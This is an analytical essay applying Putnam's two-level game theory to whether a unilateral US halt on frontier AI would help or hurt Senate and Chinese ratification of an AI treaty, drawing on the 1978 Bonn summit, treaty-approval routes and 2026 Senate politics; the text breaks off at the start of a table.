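# Does halting AI at home help or hurt the ratification of an AI treaty?

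## How domestic ratification shapes international bargaining

An international treaty needs approval in each country that negotiates it, and leaders who reach agreement abroad sometimes fail to get that approval at home. This problem matters for proposals to halt frontier AI development, meaning work on models more capable than those that already exist, because under some of them one country would stop first and seek a treaty with the others later. Suppose Congress passes a law that imposes such a halt, and two years later the president brings the Senate a treaty for a vote that would bind China to the same limits. By then senators, companies and voters will have lived with the halt, and that experience may have made them more or less willing to accept the treaty.

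Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 3, 2026, that would halt advanced AI development in the United States without waiting for international agreements. It has not become law. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence mainly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause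 would be a unilateral halt, meaning a national law or order that stops or limits advanced AI development before other countries have bound themselves to do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

### Two tables

The usual framework for problems of this kind comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) described many international negotiations as two-level games. In a two-level game, a leader, called the chief negotiator, bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. Level I is the bargaining between governments that leads to a tentative agreement, and Level II is the separate discussions inside each country about whether to ratify it.

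Negotiation and ratification overlap in practice, as Putnam acknowledged. Leaders sound out legislators and interest groups before negotiating, and talks can end without any vote if leaders expect rejection at home. For example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted an arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed once the public learned of them.

Ratification in this theory means any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs in order to take effect. A US Senate vote is one example. Another is the response of labour unions in an indebted country to an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, regardless of what parliament did. Ratification does not require democracy either. In 1930, for example, the Japanese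 military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty could pass the Senate and still fail in the United States if Congress never funded the inspections, and China would have a ratification process even without a contested vote.

Both countries must ratify the identical text, so an amendment at Level II counts as a rejection unless the other country accepts it. The people who decide on ratification therefore compare the treaty with having no agreement, not with a better treaty. Putnam's example is Lynn Martin, a congresswoman who disliked parts of the 1986 tax reform bill but voted for it because the alternative was no reform at all.

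Putnam's central concept is a country's win-set, which contains all the possible agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can conclude a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap.

A leader may also intend to keep an international promise but be unable to because ratification fails at home. Simpler models of international politics leave out this involuntary defection, which differs from voluntary defection, where a government reneges because it gains from cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Between 1985 and 1987, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that the Reagan administration could deliver a promised cut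 in the budget deficit, even if the president was sincere. Fear of involuntary defection can thus prevent an agreement even between governments that trust each other's intentions.

### Why a smaller win-set helps before it hurts

A small win-set has an advantage as well as a cost. Putnam showed this with a line on which two countries, X and Y, have directly opposed interests. In this example, which adds invented numbers to his line, X's preferred terms are at 0 and Y's are at 100. X's legislature would ratify anything from 0 to 60, and Y's would ratify anything from 30 to 100. Any deal between 30 and 60 can pass in both countries, and if the negotiators split the difference, they settle at 45.

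Now suppose Y adopts a stricter rule for ratification, such as a larger majority, and the worst deal its legislature would accept moves from 30 to 50. The range of possible deals narrows to 50–60, and its midpoint rises ten points in Y's favor, to 55. Y then goes further and requires unanimity, so that nothing below 75 can pass. X still cannot ratify anything above 60, so no deal is possible, and both countries lose agreements they could have ratified under the original rules.

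If Y is the United States and X is China, the line might measure how much of a treaty's burden falls on China. A halt that made the Senate somewhat more demanding could then help the United States get better terms from China, but one that made the Senate much more demanding could leave no terms that both countries would accept. Evidence that a halt provokes opposition is therefore not enough to show that it hurts the treaty. That also depends on how much opposition the halt provokes and how far apart the two countries' positions were beforehand.

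The negotiators in this example know exactly where each limit lies. Putnam noted that negotiators with such knowledge would never submit a treaty that was bound to fail. Actual leaders have to guess, and they guess badly about other countries. In 1978, most American officials did not understand the domestic game that the West German chancellor was playing, even though they were negotiating with him.

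### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam identified three kinds of influence on the size of a win-set: the preferences and coalitions of domestic groups, the institutions through which they decide, and the strategies of the negotiators.

The less people expect to lose if talks fail, the fewer agreements they will accept. Citizens of large, self-sufficient countries tend to lose little, so Putnam expected a country such as the United States to make fewer agreements than small open economies do and to drive harder bargains in those it makes. When the burdens of an agreement fall on a few groups, those groups have special influence over ratification. Public controversy can draw in other groups that worry less about talks failing, as seems to have happened with the treaty that transferred the Panama Canal. Woodrow Wilson instead expected public attention to help ratification. He toured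 the country in 1919 to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it. A national halt on AI would very likely make the subject controversial well before any treaty reached the Senate, which could draw in groups that are less worried about failing to reach an agreement.

Requiring a two-thirds vote leaves a smaller win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified, than requiring a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set because a leader can count on more votes for a wider range of deals. Leaders who are free of domestic pressure can ratify more deals, but they bargain from a weaker position abroad because the diplomats of an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly claim that opinion at home rules out a concession. If this is right, Chinese negotiators should find it easier than American ones to get an AI treaty ratified, and harder to use domestic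 opposition as an excuse.

Negotiators can also change the size of a win-set. They may offer side payments, which are benefits given to a domestic group or legislator in return for support and are often unrelated to the treaty. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects and other benefits to senators who were undecided on the Panama Canal treaties. A side payment is useful to the extent that it makes ratification more likely, so a small favour to an undecided senator can do more than a large benefit spread across the whole country. Leaders may instead cite their constraints at home to get better terms (hand-tying). Pressure from abroad may also shift the domestic debate for or against an agreement (reverberation).

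Putnam drops his initial assumption that the chief negotiator is an honest broker without policy views. Leaders can refuse to sign or submit a deal that would pass. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, as would Britain and France, but Wilson rejected the reservations. Leaders also avoid treaties that would require them to build a different coalition from the one that put them in office. A president who had won an election on an AI halt might be reluctant to submit a treaty that loosened it, even if the treaty had the votes to pass.

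### Hawks, doves and more complicated divisions

Putnam called an issue homogeneous when nearly everyone in a country wants the same things and people differ only in how much they would risk to get them. His examples include the American–Soviet talks on strategic arms. No American complained that a proposed treaty cut Soviet weapons too deeply, but hawks and doves disagreed about whether to hold out for more at the risk of a breakdown. On such issues, every concession the negotiator wins abroad improves the odds of ratification at home. Domestic division only hinders agreement, because hard-line opponents may block the result.

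Other issues, which Putnam called heterogeneous, divide domestic groups in several directions. Some Americans opposed the Versailles treaty because it treated Germany too harshly and others because it treated Germany too leniently, so tougher terms would have gained some votes and lost others. Such divisions make the negotiator's task harder, but some groups in the other country may want what the negotiator wants, and a divided country may be able to ratify more agreements than a united one.

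Putnam showed how with an example in which a country can choose between agreement A, agreement B and no agreement. Its citizens rank the three as follows.

| Share of citizens | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | No agreement | B |
| 45% | B | No agreement | A |
| 10% | B | A | No agreement |

In a vote between A and no agreement, A wins with 55 percent, made up of the 45 percent who like it best and the 10 percent who would accept either deal. B beats no agreement by the same margin. Both agreements are therefore in the win-set, although B would beat A in a purely domestic vote. Now suppose that 90 percent rank A first, no agreement second and B last, while the remaining 10 percent keep their ranking. A then has unanimous support against no agreement, but B gets only 10 percent and is no longer in the win-set, so the country can ratify fewer agreements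 even though it is more united.

The result assumes that ratification takes a simple majority. If it takes two-thirds, 55 percent is not enough, so the divided country can ratify neither A nor B, while the united country can still ratify A. If the rest of the population is split evenly, both deals can pass only when at least a third of the total would accept either one. Under the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties, division at home therefore helps only if many senators would prefer almost any reasonable treaty to none.

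An AI treaty would probably combine the two patterns. It would resemble the strategic arms talks in limiting a rival's military technology, and few senators would object that it restrained China too much. But it would also be economic regulation that affected companies that train models, companies that use them, investors and workers unevenly, so these groups could want different treaties.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

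Putnam built the theory around a case in which divisions at home made an agreement possible. After the first oil shock, the Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies and so pull the rest of the West out of its slump. Both governments objected that careful countries should not have to rescue spendthrift ones, and they blamed American oil imports and the weak dollar. Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure* described a tense three-hour meeting at which Chancellor Helmut Schmidt lectured the US Treasury secretary on America's economic "sins", including its lack of a coherent energy programme.

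Seven heads of government nevertheless reached a package deal at Bonn in July 1978. Their communiqué, which 

 reproduces as *Declaration, Bonn Summit* (1978), records the main exchanges. West Germany would propose new measures worth up to 1 percent of its national product. The United States would raise the price of its oil, which government controls held down, to the world level by the end of 1980. Japan would aim for growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's.

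Leaders at the Bonn summit bargained with their domestic audiences in mind. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda did not want Japan's 7 percent growth target in the text, because the Japanese people might feel that the others had singled Japan out and critics at home would ask why he had agreed to it. He told his colleagues that they could quote him on the 7 percent in conversation. He eventually accepted Carter's formula of 1.5 points above the previous year, after observing that anyone could add this to last year's 5.4 percent. In his closing remarks, archived by The American Presidency Project, Carter stressed that each leader had been careful to promise only what he could deliver.

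Putnam attributes the deal to a minority inside each government that already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. In Bonn, officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry favoured a stimulus, as did the Social Democrats and the unions, but they had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, and the banks. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus too, but pretended to be reluctant to the end. In Tokyo, business interests and the trade ministry used American pressure against the finance ministry. One finance official attributed the outcome 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed fifty-fifty. In Washington, economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy than the president's political aides did, and American negotiators occasionally asked foreign governments to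 press the United States harder.

The package also changed what each domestic group could get. Suppose most Americans oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in return for jobs in export industries. Congress cannot make that trade alone, because the jobs depend on faster growth abroad. A president who secures that growth from Germany and Japan can offer the trade. Putnam called this synergistic linkage, and it does not require anyone to change their preferences.

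The leaders kept nearly all their promises. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He could have accepted their concessions without keeping his own pledge, but almost nobody in his administration dismissed it as irrelevant. In April 1979 he ordered a gradual end to price controls that would bring American prices to the world level by October 1981, some months later than the communiqué had promised and safely after the 1980 election.

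Bonn is weaker evidence about an AI treaty than it may look. Putnam conceded that his central claim, that these policies would very probably not have come about without the summit, is hard to establish. The American pledge also never faced a two-thirds vote. In *Bonn Economic Summit Conference Informal Exchange With Reporters*, Carter hoped that Congress would act on his energy legislation without delay, but opponents there kept blocking the end of price controls, so he used his administrative powers instead. The order of events would also be different with a unilateral halt. The German and Japanese expansionists got their policy through the agreement, whereas supporters of an AI halt would already have theirs before negotiations began. They would therefore have less to gain from a deal unless they also cared about AI development abroad.

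### What the theory leaves open

Putnam presented two-level games as a metaphor, wrote that "metaphors are not theories", and hoped that others would do the formal work. One difficulty is that game theory needs fixed players and payoffs, while much of real bargaining involves trying to change them. If foreign pressure changes what domestic groups want, an analyst cannot solve the domestic game first and then use the result in the international one.

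To predict which treaties will pass, the framework also needs a separate account of who holds power at home. Putnam thought it could work with theories as different as Marxism and interest-group pluralism. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, calls Putnam's conception of domestic ratification underdeveloped and proposes to treat every government as the agent of domestic principals, who differ between countries and over time. That amendment seems useful for China, where the people whose consent matters are harder to identify than the hundred US senators. Later case studies have widened the evidence, including eleven in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade.

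In this theory, the effect of a unilateral halt on ratification depends on the no-agreement outcome, the groups that take part in ratification, and the number of votes required. The theory does not predict whether a halt helps or hurts, and two rival hypotheses are consistent with it.

The coalition hypothesis is that a halt at home enlarges the win-set, the range of treaties the Senate would ratify. The halt would strengthen groups that want to keep the limits, and it would give the companies under those limits a reason to want them applied to foreign rivals too.

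The backlash hypothesis is that a halt shrinks the win-set. The halt would cause losses at home while rivals carry on, which would mobilise companies, investors and security hawks (people who prioritise military and technological advantage over a rival and distrust agreements that limit it). The president could then be unable to negotiate a treaty that China accepts and that wins enough votes in the Senate.

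## Who would have to approve an AI treaty

The size of a win-set depends partly on how many people must approve the agreement. American law offers three ways to approve an international agreement, and the number of senators required ranges from none to 67. A president who wants an AI treaty would therefore have to choose a method of approval as well as negotiate a text. Arms control law limits that choice, as does the need for money and enforcement powers that only Congress can provide.

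### The American routes

Under Article II of the Constitution, the president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. That means 67 votes if all 100 take part. The House of Representatives has no vote. Senators can attach conditions by simple majority, and if a condition changes what was agreed, the president has to go back to the other government. Unlike a bill, a treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next, so its supporters can wait for a more favorable Senate. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, has been before the Senate since 1994.

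Presidents now use this route sparingly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Barack Obama sent the Senate fewer than 40 treaties in eight years. Many that still pass are uncontroversial. For example, senators approved Montenegro's entry into NATO by 97 to 2 in 2017, and the entry of Finland and Sweden by 95 to 1 in 2022.

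Treaties with determined opponents have a mixed record. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed with 48 votes in 1999, and a UN convention on disability rights failed with 61 in 2012, five short of two-thirds of those voting. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, and the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, passed by 69 to 27 in 2022. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START and 21 for Kigali, and neither would have passed without them.

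The second route is a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve by passing an ordinary law. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, by 234 to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate. The same Senate vote would have defeated it as an Article II treaty. Congress can also authorise the president in advance to conclude an agreement within limits it sets.

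In practice, most laws need 60 votes in the Senate rather than a simple majority, because it takes 60 votes to end debate and a minority can block a bill by refusing to end it, which is called a filibuster. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) explains that opponents do not have to keep talking and can simply vote against ending debate. Trade agreements such as NAFTA avoided the filibuster because Congress had agreed beforehand to limit debate on them and allow no amendments, but it has created no such procedure for AI.

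A simple majority of senators can effectively override the chamber's rules, and Democrats disagree about whether to use that power on the filibuster. *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen raised the issue in his unsuccessful bid to lead the party's senators. The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, quoted in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), expects the filibuster to end in its present form if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. The Senate could then approve an AI agreement by statute with 51 votes, but an Article II treaty would still need 67 because the Constitution sets that threshold.

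A president can also act alone. Jimmy Carter settled the Iranian hostage crisis in January 1981 with an executive agreement that Congress never voted on, and the Supreme Court upheld the main measures that carried it out. Such agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has already granted. They suit commitments about what the government itself will do, such as sharing information about dangerous incidents. A promise that American companies will stop training certain models is harder to keep, because the president generally needs a statute to order them to stop. The next president can also withdraw, as Donald Trump did twice from the Paris climate agreement, which Obama had joined without a Senate vote.

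### Arms control law and AI

Congress has restricted the third route for weapons. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. 2573) bars any action under a statute if that action would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". It makes exceptions for Article II treaties and for agreements that Congress authorises by further legislation. Richard Nixon used both exceptions in 1972. He submitted the treaty limiting missile defences to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, and the interim agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, to both houses as a joint resolution.

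Whether section 33 applies to an AI agreement depends on what the agreement covers. The act does not define armaments, and a limit on training commercial models would not obviously count as a limit on armaments. A ban on certain military systems, or on frontier training by the Defense Department, would be much more likely to count. An agreement with China would probably have to include military projects, since otherwise either government could move the forbidden work into a defence laboratory. The case for skipping Congress therefore gets weaker as the treaty becomes more thorough.

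A president's lawyers could reply that the section covers action taken under statutes and so does not limit the president's independent constitutional powers. No court has settled the point, and courts tend to avoid such disputes between Congress and the president. The practical risk would be political, because the Senate declared when approving several past arms treaties that it intends to accept militarily significant limits only through the treaty power. Senators from both parties might defend that position even if they liked the agreement. An executive agreement therefore looks suitable for preliminary steps, such as talks on verification, but doubtful for a binding halt.

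### A second vote on implementing legislation

Even if two-thirds of the Senate approved an AI treaty, Congress may also have to pass a law to carry it out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the country internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress passes such a law. A treaty also cannot appropriate money, and criminal penalties need a statute. An AI treaty would need rules for private developers, penalties for breaking them, access for inspectors to data centres, and a budget. Both houses would have to agree to these, and the legislation would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

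Congress can greatly change how a treaty is carried out when it writes the implementing law, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26 in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. American officials had promised other governments a stricter system than Congress delivered, a mild case of involuntary defection.

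A unilateral halt could make this stage easier. If Congress had already passed a law that limited training, licensed developers and set penalties, much of the implementing legislation would exist before the treaty did. The same law could authorise the president to conclude a matching agreement with China, so that the vote on the halt also served as the vote on the treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill includes an instruction to negotiate but does not approve the result in advance. The risk of passing the halt first is that opponents could later repeal it, removing the domestic law on which the treaty relied without having to vote against a treaty.

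### The pivotal senator after the 2026 election

Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026. CBS News' *2026 Senate midterm election results as Democrats win control* lists gains in Maine, Iowa, Ohio, North Carolina, Texas, South Carolina and Kansas, which gave the party at least 54 seats. Scott Colom then defeated Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi (PBS News, *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi*, 2026). Alaska was the last seat to flip and brought Democrats to 56, including two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Republicans will hold the other 44 seats from January.

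In a ranking of the 100 senators from most to least willing to accept a given treaty, the pivotal senator is the one whose vote completes the required majority. If every Democrat is more willing than every Republican, the result for the new Senate is as follows.

| Route | Votes needed if all 100 vote | Republicans needed | Pivotal senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 | 11 | The 11th most willing Republican |
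| Approval by law, with the filibuster | 60 | 4 | The 4th most willing Republican |
| Approval by law, without the filibuster | 51 | 0 | A Democrat |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | 0 | 0 | None |

A quarter of Republican senators would have to support an Article II treaty. More than that backed the Kigali Amendment in 2022, so it may be possible, but Kigali did not limit a technology with obvious military uses. Bernstein thinks Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is the only Republican likely to join Democrats on most bills, which would leave even the 60-vote route three votes short. Judging by the events of autumn 2026, votes on AI may follow party lines less closely than votes on most bills.

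The table counts all 56 Democrats as voting for the treaty, which is optimistic. Several of them will represent states that usually vote Republican. Trump carried Alaska by 13.1 points in 2024, for example, as Hanson noted. Gregory Wawro, a political scientist who has written a history of the filibuster, warned in Greene's article against expecting the Democrats to all vote the same way. For each Democrat who votes against the treaty, the president needs another Republican vote.

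A law halting AI needs 60 votes in the Senate, so one that just passes would leave an Article II treaty seven votes short even if everyone who voted for the halt also voted for the treaty. Either the experience of living under the halt or the treaty's terms would have to win over seven more senators. If Congress enacted the halt over a president's veto, it would need two-thirds of both houses, so the Senate would already have a majority large enough to approve the treaty. A halt by presidential order would not show how many senators might support a treaty.

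Every route needs a willing president, because only the president can conclude the agreement. Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. This Senate will sit only for 2027 and 2028, so a treaty from the next president would go to a different Senate. All the thresholds in the table except the filibuster's would still apply, but the number of Republicans needed would change.

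### What senators did about AI in autumn 2026

Seventeen Democratic senators gave the clearest support for an agreement in a letter to Trump on September 23, the day before a planned summit with Xi Jinping. Van Hollen led the letter, and the signers included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models, and a way to verify compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, and wanted Congress to continue work on domestic safeguards without waiting for Beijing.

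The 17 senators who signed were a little over a third of the Democratic caucus, which then had 47 members, and 50 short of the 67 votes a treaty needs. Others may have agreed without signing. But the signers had asked the president only to consider a pause, which did not commit them to support any particular treaty text. Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A senator can want both, but the two requests reflect different ideas of how to deal with China.

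Republican senators disagreed over rules for AI. On September 16, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. The act would require developers of advanced models to be able to shut them down. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the bill, objecting that the requirement could cover search engines and medical software, as Anadolu Agency reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that he had chosen the fast procedure because he thought a wider AI bill was impossible before the midterms.

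Two weeks later the Democrat Mark Warner used the same procedure for a bill on access to AI models before their release. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Warner's office, cited in Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sought an ordinary vote on their bill. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and assess dangers that include loss of control (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The senators wrote to congressional leaders that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

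Party leaders were working on a broader bill. Senate negotiators wanted it to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By September 11, the bipartisan negotiators disagreed about how far to go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). On September 29, Cruz and his Democratic counterpart, Amy Klobuchar, said the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he wanted to continue, but the committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

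These failures are weak evidence about whether a treaty could get 67 votes, because a single objection blocks a request for unanimous consent. Suppose each of the 99 senators other than the sponsor independently had a 5 percent chance of objecting. The request would fail more than 99 times in 100, even though about 95 senators on average had no objection. Only Paul and Cruz had to reveal their positions, and those were on two domestic bills.

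The stalled talks are somewhat more informative, because they involved people who wanted a bill and still could not agree on one. But part of the dispute over AI legislation concerned state law, which a treaty might not raise. Cantwell, for instance, opposed overriding state rules in favour of a weak federal standard. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because, he said, the United States would lose its lead over China. That objection would be weaker against a verified treaty that stopped both countries. Some senators might accept domestic testing rules but reject a treaty because they distrust China or dislike international inspectors.

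The events of the autumn show that opinion on AI does not simply follow party lines. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation but that both parties were divided internally. Hawley and Kennedy seem natural candidates for the first Republican votes, though neither bill required the United States to stop anything. There is no public evidence of the other nine votes.

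### How China would approve a treaty

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. Ministries send a signed treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet, which reviews it and passes it to the committee. If a majority of the committee's members approve, the president ratifies the treaty. A 1990 law requires this procedure for several kinds of treaties, including political treaties and those that conflict with existing Chinese law. An AI treaty would very likely have to go through it.

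The Communist Party's leadership would decide before any such vote, so the Standing Committee has no equivalent of a pivotal senator. The leadership can still use the committee to delay a treaty by leaving it there unapproved. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the government later submitted it to the legislature, which has never approved it. Beijing has had little reason to hurry since the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. If the Senate delayed an AI treaty, China could also delay it without rejecting it.

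Identifying whose consent the leadership would want is harder. Xi heads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so he could overrule almost anyone. But the military would probably have a strong claim to be heard on a treaty that limited its AI projects. Ministries would also differ, because the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services while other departments promote industry and technology. The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described Chinese policymaking in the 1980s as bargaining among ministries and provinces that could delay or weaken decisions from above. Xi has concentrated power since then, and outsiders have little evidence about how much of that bargaining survives.

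Local governments and companies have no formal role in ratification, but they still matter under Putnam's broad definition of the term. If provincial officials in China protect a laboratory that breaks the limits, the country will have failed to carry out a treaty that its central government approved.

### Would approval in Beijing be enough?

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced by an international treaty and by national regulators with considerable independence from politicians. These regulators would license large models, and could halt training and dissolve companies that broke the rules. Critics citing China's political economy object that a regulator there could not remain independent, that local officials would shield favoured companies, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the plan's limits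 on computing power.

Critics are right that Chinese regulators are not independent. They answer to the party, and they often enforce rules in campaigns that begin and end with political priorities. Critics often cite the payments company Ant Group, whose 2020 share offering would have been the largest in history until regulators stopped it two days before trading began. The case is good evidence that regulators can act quickly against a powerful company when the leadership wants them to, and poor evidence for the critics' conclusion that companies control their regulators. A treaty enforced this way would depend on the leadership's continued support, whereas an independent agency is supposed to enforce rules without it.

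A more realistic design could be modelled on China's civil nuclear industry. Its safety regulator is not independent of the party either, but it is technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese civilian facilities. These inspections are narrower than an AI treaty would need, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to offer.

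The worry about local officials is better supported. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. AI companies bring a province investment and prestige, so officials would have similar reasons to protect them. But frontier training has so far taken place at far fewer sites than heavy industry, which should make central inspection easier.

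China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is perhaps a closer comparison, because it also concerned buildings full of computers. Provinces that had welcomed miners closed their operations within months, and China's measured share of global Bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing. By early 2022 it had recovered to about a fifth, as covert operations came to light. Beijing could evidently shut down an industry quickly but not keep all of it shut. Frontier training is less suited than mining to small, scattered groups, though the difference would shrink if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

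Of these problems, evasion by companies is the least specific to China. An American laboratory could also split its training into pieces that each fell below a legal threshold. Chinese companies may face weaker internal checks and less risk of lawsuits, but many have party committees that could report violations if their superiors rewarded them for doing so.

Chinese approval would therefore be easier to obtain than American approval but harder for outsiders to trust, and that distrust could lose the treaty votes in the Senate. IANS reported that the 17 senators who asked Trump to consider a pause were already unsure how consistently China applied its existing rules on testing and registering AI. Those senators were among the most favourable to an agreement, so the 11th Republican would presumably want more proof.

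## How a halt at home changes the ratification vote

If the United States has already halted AI alone, rejecting the treaty would leave it restrained while China stayed free to continue. The 11th Republican might also, for that reason, vote for a treaty that he or she would have rejected when neither country had limits, because it would at least bind China too.

Halting first could help ratification because, under Putnam's rule, people who ratify a treaty compare it with the outcome if there is no agreement. After a unilateral halt, that outcome is that only the home country is restrained, rather than nobody. Groups that dislike one-sided restraint should then prefer a treaty that also restrains the rival. The argument's weak premise is that the halt would survive if the treaty failed, because senators who dislike the halt could repeal it instead of ratifying the treaty.

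The premise about groups that dislike one-sided restraint has some support. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. Both statements appear in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man has a vote in the Senate, but both clearly prefer joint restraint to restraint at home alone.

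Senators would probably grow more eager to end a one-sided halt as the American lead shrank, either by ratifying a treaty that binds rivals too or by repealing the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival six months behind a leader that stops. The rival takes 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer of these left to learn from as the gap closes. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative and do not measure China's actual position. If they are roughly right, a halt would start to erode the American lead at once and could eliminate it within about a year.

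### The fallback in school budget votes

Putnam took the link between the no-agreement outcome and the win-set from work on local taxes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The worse the outcome of rejection is for voters, the larger the budget officials can get approved. Suppose a typical voter wants a school budget of 100 and minds an excess as much as a shortfall of the same size. She will accept a budget as high as 200 if rejection means a budget of zero, but no higher than 110 if rejection means a budget of 90.

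A change in Oregon law showed that the fallback affects real votes, at least on school taxes. Before 1987, a school district that lost its budget vote often had to operate with very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, it could keep at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

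Neither the voters nor the officials in Oregon could choose the fallback, however. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, it was based on the district's 1916 spending, plus 6 percent a year. Senators considering a treaty would face a fallback that can be changed, because a halt is an ordinary law that Congress can repeal or an order that a president can revoke.

Some bills already use a halt as a fallback. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. Companies that wanted to build would have a reason to support such a law. The pause in the later bill by Sanders and Casar could end without a treaty, once the new regulator had set its rules. If senators rejected a treaty after that, regulated development could continue at home,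 with superintelligence banned under the bill. This fallback is milder than a full halt, so it would put less pressure on senators to ratify.

### An invented Senate

Game theory about AI agreements has mostly left out domestic politics. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, a 2026 paper on whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, treats each country as a single player and leaves its internal politics to future work. The example below uses invented groups and numbers to show how the argument works, and does not estimate the views of actual senators. Each number is the value, from 0 to 10, that a group places on an outcome.

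| Group | Senators | No restraint | Home halt only | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
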